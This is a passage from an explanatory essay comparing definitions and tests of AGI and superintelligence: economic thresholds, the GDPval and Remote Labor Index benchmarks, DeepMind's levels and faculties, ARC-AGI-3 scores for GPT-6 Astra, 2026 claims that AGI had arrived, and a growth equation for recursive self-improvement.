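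Musk's case went to trial on the day of the announcement. Although OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, the jury did not have to define AGI. The Information reports that the judge told jurors the case was about broken promises, not technology, and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

In almost seven years, the two companies never published an economic definition of AGI that an outsider could apply, even with billions of dollars at stake, and they eventually replaced AGI with calendar years in their agreement. The end of the clause does not prove that nobody could write a workable definition, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its products through other cloud providers. OpenAI's new principles, published the same week, also give AGI less prominence than the Charter did, according to heise online's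 *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Transformative AI, remote workers and "powerful AI"

Other writers have set economic thresholds without relying on the Charter's wording. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on AI's effect on the world and does not require AI to resemble a human. A system that could design new materials and medicines but not hold a conversation might qualify, while a very capable general system would not if governments prevented its use, at least under the main definition.

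Karnofsky recognised that this was hard to judge in advance and added more specific conditions, any of which would be enough. One is that AI can do, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, in 2016. This version settles much of what the Charter leaves open. It fixes the year, so work still counts after AI makes it cheap. It also includes cost and allows either jobs or wages to count, though the AI in the invented economy would fail on both.

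The "drop-in remote worker" is a narrower idea that excludes physical work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described it in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and works independently on projects for weeks. He expected something like this by 2027. The idea makes "highly autonomous" more concrete, because an employer can ask whether the agent needs more supervision than a person in the same job.

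"Drop-in" also refers to adoption. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a tool that can only do parts of a job. Aschenbrenner thought an agent that fitted into an existing job could spread faster, so the economic effect might come suddenly, before companies had made full use of earlier and weaker models. His argument depends on employers trusting the agent with the same access and responsibility as a person. A bank might be slow to do that even if the agent's work were excellent.

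Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, which he considers imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and complete tasks that take people days or weeks. It has no body but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developers could run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

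Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. His standard for intellectual work is far above the Charter's, since a system could outperform most employees without approaching a Nobel laureate. It is lower in another respect, because it doesn't require the system to do most of the economy's work. Powerful AI might speed up biology while nurses and builders carried on as before. He also expected slow experiments, scarce data and legal restrictions to limit how fast it could change the world.

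### Testing AI on paid work

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure directly how well AI does work that people are paid for. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) designed *GDPval*, named after gross domestic product. They chose 44 occupations that pay high total wages and consist mainly of computer work, all from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced in their jobs, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

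Other professionals from the same occupation judge whether the AI's work is better than, worse than or as good as a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in almost 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

An 83% score does not mean that AI can do 83% of jobs, or even all of the work in one job. *GDPval* gives the model a full description of each task and the necessary files, and in its original form allows only one attempt. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants, notice that a file is missing, or change direction halfway through a project. The choice of occupations also limits what the score shows. In the invented economy, a test of this kind would cover the bookkeepers, customer-service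 agents and programmers but leave out most of the work of nurses and builders, who earn 63% of all wages.

The *Remote Labor Index* by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, produced much lower scores at about the same time. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in areas such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average and were worth more than $140,000 in total. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

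Within weeks of each other, *GDPval* showed AI close to equalling human experts and the *Remote Labor Index* showed it failing at almost everything. Both results can be right, because the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index* were about four times as long on average, and many required the agent to handle video, sound or three-dimensional models. An agent that did most of a project well but delivered a damaged file would fail, because the client could not use the work. A forecaster who expected AI to "outperform humans at paid digital tasks" would therefore have seen rapid progress in *GDPval* and very little in the *Remote Labor Index*. These launch scores describe the models of autumn 2025 and are a poor guide to how their successors would do.

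*GDPval* tests ability on well-specified tasks, and the *Remote Labor Index* tests whether an agent can finish a whole project unaided. High scores on both would be much stronger evidence of AGI in the economic sense than a high score on only one. But both tests leave out physical work and most work that depends on dealing with other people over time, and neither measures whether companies use AI for the work it covers.

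### For and against an economic definition

The main advantage of the economic definition is that people need to plan for what it describes. A government preparing for unemployment, or a student choosing a profession, gains more from knowing when AI could do most paid work than when it will reach a certain score on Legg and Hutter's scale. Work also provides a threshold that the formal measures lack, since economists already collect figures on jobs, hours and wages. Because jobs vary so much, a machine that could do most of them would probably need a broad range of abilities.

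Critics can reply that this last point is only probable. Developers could train AI separately on each existing occupation, with enormous amounts of data, and produce systems that did most current work but could not learn an occupation that appeared the following year. In Chollet's terms, such systems would have a great deal of skill and little intelligence. A defender of the economic sense might answer that ordinary jobs are full of surprises, so a system that could not learn would soon fail at them. That answer is persuasive for nursing or management, but less so for processing standard forms. Nilsson avoided the problem by requiring systems that people could teach, and a forecaster could restore that requirement.

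AGI in the economic sense is hard to measure separately from adoption. The Charter refers to what systems can do, but wages and employment reflect only what employers have chosen to use. Forecasters who want to measure ability must test it directly and decide which tasks represent "most economically valuable work".

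## Can AGI be tested for, and had any system passed by late 2026?

A test of AGI in the broad sense has to cover much more than paid work. Its designers must decide which abilities make up human thinking, how to measure them and how well a machine must do to pass. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, acknowledges in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

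Any test for AGI can wrongly pass or fail a machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. A machine may pass by a similar shortcut, and a capable machine may fail because the format is unfamiliar or it cannot perceive the material properly.

In September 2026, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, matched human players on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games. OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, did not make that claim.

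### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up a grid that divides AI into narrow and general and sets a percentile for every level of performance above the lowest.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
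| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches across most cognitive tasks. The ChatGPT of 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall because it was weaker at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They also consider some abilities essential to generality, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

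Shane Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. On the grid, Morris and colleagues place that definition at the Competent level, the 50th percentile of skilled adults. They think OpenAI's Charter fits Virtuoso better, which is the 99th percentile. On their reading, a forecaster who uses OpenAI's definition is waiting for a much more capable system than a forecaster who uses Legg's.

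Autonomy has its own scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is a fully independent agent. In between, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator or an expert that leads the work with a person's guidance. Greater ability makes greater autonomy possible but does not require it. A company could build a Virtuoso AGI and let it act only when asked a question. That system would be AGI on the grid, but it might not be "highly autonomous" in the Charter's sense.

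Morris and colleagues did not build a test for their levels. They left open which tasks it should contain and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also fail at some tasks. Suppose a test had 100 tasks and a system equalled the median skilled adult on 92 of them. It would be a Competent AGI with a pass mark of 90 but not with one of 95. They also wanted testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do. Without an agreed test, assigning a level to a new model is a judgement on which two careful people may disagree.

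*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the levels for stating clearly what role generality and autonomy play, but notes that the choice of benchmarks and any future revision still depend on the laboratory that wrote the levels. That is a reasonable worry, since the company is itself trying to build AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid has five grades of performance above "No AI" but only two of generality, narrow and general. They propose five grades of generality too, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

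### Ten faculties and a human sample

In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team, which included Morris and Legg, proposed a way to build the missing test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight.

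Testers would give a system a range of private tasks that isolate each faculty, and an independent body would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The testers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

The sample would consist of adults with at least a secondary education, chosen to represent the population. This is a lower standard than in Levels of AGI, which uses only skilled adults.

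The standard is higher than it looks in another way, because a system above the human median in all ten faculties would do something most people cannot. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion would be larger, but still well under half. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, and they do not label any of their example profiles "AGI".

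Nobody could have completed such a profile when the paper was written. It found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests were public, so a model might have been trained on the answers. The gap in tests of learning is a particular problem because the ability to learn is central to the broad sense of AGI.

Burnell and colleagues would also test a whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone, because the whole system is closer to what people use. They concede that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

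### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, published five months earlier, does set a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They divide these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

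A standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and derived their ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, which they divide among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, a system can earn 4 points for linking new pieces of information, such as a name and a face, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A grader sets the tasks and adds up the points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

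| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

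GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for remembering what a user had told it the day before. A very different system, one moderately good at everything, could also have scored 57.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights because a system that scores 90% in speed and zero in memory storage still gains 9 points for its speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, warning that a model could total 90 with no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting all ten results.

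Different weights would change the total a good deal. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74. If the three memory domains counted for 20% each instead, it would score 44.

Forecasting AGI from these totals gives a different date for each set of weights. A straight line through GPT-4's score in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025 reaches 100 in early 2029 with equal weights, in 2027 with the weights that favour knowledge, and in 2032 with those that favour memory. The weights change how close a system appears to be to AGI, but a total of 100 always requires full marks in every domain, so a system must reach it on all three scales at the same moment. The projected dates differ because each line lets progress in some domains make up for the complete lack of progress in memory storage.

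A more basic disagreement is whether workarounds should count. Developers often compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very large amount of text with each task, and reduce its factual errors by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they make AI look more general than it is. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how. The case for counting workarounds is strong if they work as well as the abilities they replace, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they do, at least for tasks where the useful background builds up over days or weeks.

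The top score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it. Burnell and colleagues say existing tests of progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on their published scores in 2026. Those scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they cannot show how Astra would score, particularly since its makers may have improved its memory or vision.

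### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize focuses on the ability to learn something new, which Chollet's theory treats as the essence of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper introducing the test, describes 135 simple computer games, most of them private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the goal or the rules, and has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols so that they require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

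ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the system takes, then squaring the result. If people need 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but trying things out does, so pressing buttons at random until something works lowers the score.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. A system that finished the game using as many actions as people on the first three levels and twice as many on the last two would score 55%.

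ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. It recruited members of the public in San Francisco, had ten people try each game, and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. The 100% figure therefore does not mean that a typical person could solve every game. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. An ordinary person scored on the whole set, including the games they could not finish, would probably get well below 100%.

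When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, Astra scored 99.9% in one of two test conditions.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not establish AGI as ARC Prize defines it, which is the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the games have a narrow format, predictable rules and definite endings, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A new teacher, for example, has to learn from pupils who react to each lesson, with no definite point at which the task is complete.

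Counting actions also leaves out any practice a model had during training. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data, deliberately or not, undermined its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used coloured puzzles. It found that Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the instructions hadn't mentioned them. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. This makes memorised answers much less useful, but a model could still have practised on many similar games.

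ARC Prize created the series to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, so if Astra has closed the gap on this test and still isn't AGI, one could object that the test measured only part of the gap. ARC Prize more or less accepts this and is considering how to test open-ended innovation next. It says it had already warned at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI.

### Why Astra has two scores

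ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that show a model the state of the game and pass back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations so that Astra can keep using earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

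The games and the model were the same, so the difference comes from how much of its earlier reasoning Astra could keep. With the Standard harness, it kept only its written notes from one move to the next.

The scores at different settings support this explanation. When ARC Prize varied how much effort Astra put into reasoning, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, where it had to rely on its notes. With the Provider Adapter, which let it keep its earlier reasoning, the score ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%.

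ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses, so it decided at first to publish official scores without them. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University had built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had put some of their own understanding of the games into the software, and that understanding did not carry over to a different game.

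That objection has less force against the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI's memory features are not specific to these games. People taking the test also kept their memories between moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. The 62.7% is the better figure for ranking Astra against its rivals, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what the complete system can do, which is what Burnell and colleagues prefer to test.

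With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it was not winning by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Astra did much worse on cost. Its 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus small bonuses. Astra's result would not meet a definition of AGI that includes the words "more cheaply", however few moves it needed.

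### "AGI has arrived"

When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, introduced Astra to the press in early September, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was less cautious in an interview that the AGI Society quotes, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He had a clear commercial interest in saying so. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that Huang had recently dismissed the question of AGI as unimportant. The post was his second such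 declaration of the year. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he based the first on the popularity of AI agents.

Neither he nor Brockman named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out, so nobody could check their claims directly. That is a larger problem than his interest, which does not make him wrong. The society responded by comparing Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950.

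Much of the evidence it needed did not exist. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Several other proposed tests on its list require a body, including Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Goertzel's robot student. Astra is software, so it could not attempt these alone.

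The available results were impressive but uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but completed only 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and a human expert might not score 100% on any of them. Even so, Astra's ability in mathematics seems to be a poor guide to its ability elsewhere.

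The society also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. If AGI must be a single system, the achievement is little help in judging whether Astra qualifies.

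Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, replied that the claim was premature. He co-wrote both DeepMind frameworks, and neither has the complete set of tests needed for a firm claim. Legg works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he is no more neutral than Huang.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would "eat my hat" if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He is probably right, but whether such failures matter depends on the definition of AGI. A single failure would rule out a system that had to match people at everything, but not a Competent AGI, which needs to reach the standard only on most tasks. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argued that OpenAI's own definitions,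 which the company could not easily reject, exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

### Marcus's ten tasks

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had chosen for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

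The list grew out of five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022 and that Morris and colleagues describe. It keeps four of them: understanding a new film, understanding a new novel, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. It drops the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so it does not require a robot. A competent professional or an ordinary player could do three of the added tasks: writing accurate short biographies, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning a new video game within hours. The last three are far harder: writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

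Very few people could do even one of the last three tasks, and probably nobody alive could do all ten. A machine could complete eight without winning a Nobel Prize or an Oscar, but it would have to do at least one of the last three. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that this standard is closer to superintelligence than to AGI and that independent critics keep moving the goalposts. It notes that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then turned to a harder standard.

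The complaint about difficulty is fair, but the one about timing is weaker, because Marcus and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, before *A Definition of AGI* appeared and long before Astra. Marcus also did not need the harder standard to question Huang's claim, since Huang had not shown that Astra met the easier one.

Some researchers think AI had passed the threshold before Astra. In a comment in *Nature* earlier in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that AI with human-level intelligence already existed. They argued partly that it is unreasonable to demand that a machine do everything, since no individual person can. This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a system because of one odd failure. It is less effective against *A Definition of AGI*, under which GPT-5's inability to form lasting memories meant that it lacked an ability almost every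 adult has.

### Which definitions does Astra meet?

| Definition or test | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging AGI" | Yes | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Not tested | There is no agreed set of tasks or pass mark |
| Burnell and colleagues, above the human median in all ten faculties | Not tested | Good tests of several faculties did not exist in March 2026 |
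| *A Definition of AGI*, 100 points | Not tested | The published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, human efficiency in new games | With one harness | 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, 62.7% with the Standard harness |
| ARC Prize, learning any skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown | The games cover a small part of what people can learn |
| Turing test | Not tested | The AGI Society cites only earlier GPT models |
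| Marcus and Brundage, eight of ten tasks | Not shown | At least one success must be of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel standard |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | Existing tests cover only part of paid work |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | No | It includes physical work and requires lower costs than human workers |

Only one definition has clearly been met, and it describes a level that a much weaker chatbot had reached three years earlier. The only one that clearly hasn't been met requires machines to do every task. Most of the definitions in between remain undecided, some because nobody has built the test and others because nobody has published a result for Astra.

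*A Definition of AGI* would be the easiest of these to test Astra against. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their tasks so that anyone with access to a model could grade it, and a few of the memory tasks would be enough to show whether Astra falls short. For example, a grader could tell Astra a story on Monday, then start a new conversation on Tuesday and ask how the story ended.

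## How far above AGI is superintelligence, and how long might the step take?

There is no agreed line between AGI and superintelligence, although Forrester assumed one in complaining that Marcus was testing for something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Some definitions of superintelligence describe a machine only slightly better than what other people call AGI, while others describe one that could outperform a whole field of scientists. Forecasts of the time between AGI and superintelligence therefore depend on how each term is defined and on how much AI speeds up its own development.

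### How high is the bar for superintelligence?

The statistician I. J. Good set one of the earliest standards in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to outperform the best chess player at chess and the best lawyer at law, but it would not have to outperform a law firm. It would not need a body either, since Good mentioned only intellectual activities.

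In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Unlike Good's definition, which says "all", this one allows a few exceptions. Bostrom also described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Speed can't make up for a missing ability, so a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would probably still not learn calculus.

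The top level in Morris and colleagues' grid requires a system to outperform every human, but not by a wide margin. Good's definition requires a machine to "far" surpass humans, and Bostrom's requires it to "greatly" exceed them. A machine that narrowly beat the best human in every field would be a superintelligence by the grid's standard, but perhaps not by Good's or Bostrom's.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model for forecasting AI progress, defines superintelligence by its lead over the best humans. At virtually all cognitive tasks, that lead must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional chess player had a rating of 2,500 and the champion 2,850, a machine would need a rating of 3,550.

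Genewein and colleagues set the highest bar by comparing the machine with organisations. At a minimum, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited tools could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

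### From almost nothing to an enormous gap

The distance between AGI and superintelligence changes with each pair of definitions.

| AGI | Superintelligence | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*: almost any intellectual task a human can do | Same paper: surpasses humans in virtually all domains | Very small, if "a human" includes the best in each field |
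| OpenAI's Charter, as Morris and colleagues read it: 99th percentile of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues: better than every human | The top 1% of skilled adults |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI": 50th percentile of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues: better than every human | The top half of skilled adults |
| Genewein and colleagues: the median person | Same paper: large groups of experts | From one ordinary person to an entire research field |

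A machine that equalled the best expert in every field would almost be a superintelligence under the first pair of definitions, but not under the last. Genewein and colleagues do not draw a sharp line, because they think of intelligence as a continuous scale, like Legg and Hutter's.

A forecaster who treats HLMI as AGI could, without contradiction, expect superintelligence to come first, because Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI includes physical work and Good's definition of ultraintelligence does not. A machine that could outthink everyone alive but could not install a boiler would meet only Good's definition.

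### What copying and speed add

An AI qualifies as AGI at the level of the median person only once its weaker abilities reach that level, and by then its stronger ones may be far ahead. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. For example, a language model can take in several books in seconds.

An AGI could also work faster than a person. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 50 years puts in 100,000 hours. An AI that thought at 50 times human speed and never slept would do as much work in 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. In three years it could complete a working lifetime in each of a dozen professions. It might still lose to a world champion at chess, so it would not meet Good's standard, but it could know and do more than any one person.

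Its owners could also copy it after training, as Gubrud had pointed out, and with enough copies even Genewein and colleagues' standard begins to look reachable. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. Doing that work in one year would take 200,000 copies at human speed, or 4,000 at 50 times human speed. Suppose the first AGI is so expensive that its developer can run only 1,000 copies at human speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. At that pace, the developer could run 200,000 copies in a little over two years, even if AI contributed nothing to AI research.

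This arithmetic measures only the hours worked, not the quality of the work. The standard requires experts, but the copies may be only median workers at the task in question. A crowd of people with average mathematical ability might never prove what one great mathematician can. In Bostrom's terms, copying and acceleration produce speed and collective superintelligence, but not necessarily quality superintelligence. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical systems can gain as much from working together as specialised people do. But they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to superintelligence. They are less sure that developers can keep increasing computing power for long enough.

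### Good's feedback argument

Good argued that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could then design even better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

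His conclusion needs further assumptions. Engineers design advanced chips in large teams, so a machine better than any single engineer might still do worse than a chip company unless someone ran enough copies of it. A series of ever better machines also doesn't have to be an explosion. If the first generation takes a year to design and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth arrives after more than a thousand years. If the design time halves with each generation instead, any number of generations can arrive within two years.

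A simple equation covers both possibilities. Let I be the ability of AI systems and t be time, and suppose that ability improves at the rate:

dI/dt = c × I^p

The constant c sets the overall pace, and p measures how much greater ability speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, AI improves by the same amount each year, however capable it is. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability reaches infinity at a definite date.

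To find that date, divide both sides by I^p and integrate, which means adding up all the small changes since time 0, when ability was I₀:

1/I₀^(p−1) − 1/I^(p−1) = (p − 1) × c × t

As I grows without limit, the second term on the left shrinks to zero. The time T at which ability becomes infinite is therefore:

T = 1 / ((p − 1) × c × I₀^(p−1))

The initial growth rate is c × I₀^(p−1). If AI starts improving at a continuous rate of 50% a year and p is 2, T is 1/(1 × 0.5), or two years. If p is 1.1, T is 1/(0.1 × 0.5), or 20 years. The table shows ability over time with the same starting rate and an initial ability of 1.

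| p | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 148 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 20 | Infinite since year 2 |

After one year the first two rows are almost the same, and the third is only slightly ahead. A forecaster with a year of noisy data might not be able to tell which kind of growth was happening.

Practical limits would slow the growth long before T, but the equation could still describe a period in which progress kept getting faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker claim that AI keeps speeding up its own progress without additional people or chips.

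### Returns to research effort

Ability has no natural unit, so nobody can measure p directly. Economists instead look at how much progress extra research effort produces.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI algorithms while the number of chips stays fixed. Each time these systems halve the computing needed for a given level of ability, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much harder the next improvement is. The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In this simple case, a return above 1 has the same effect as p above 1.

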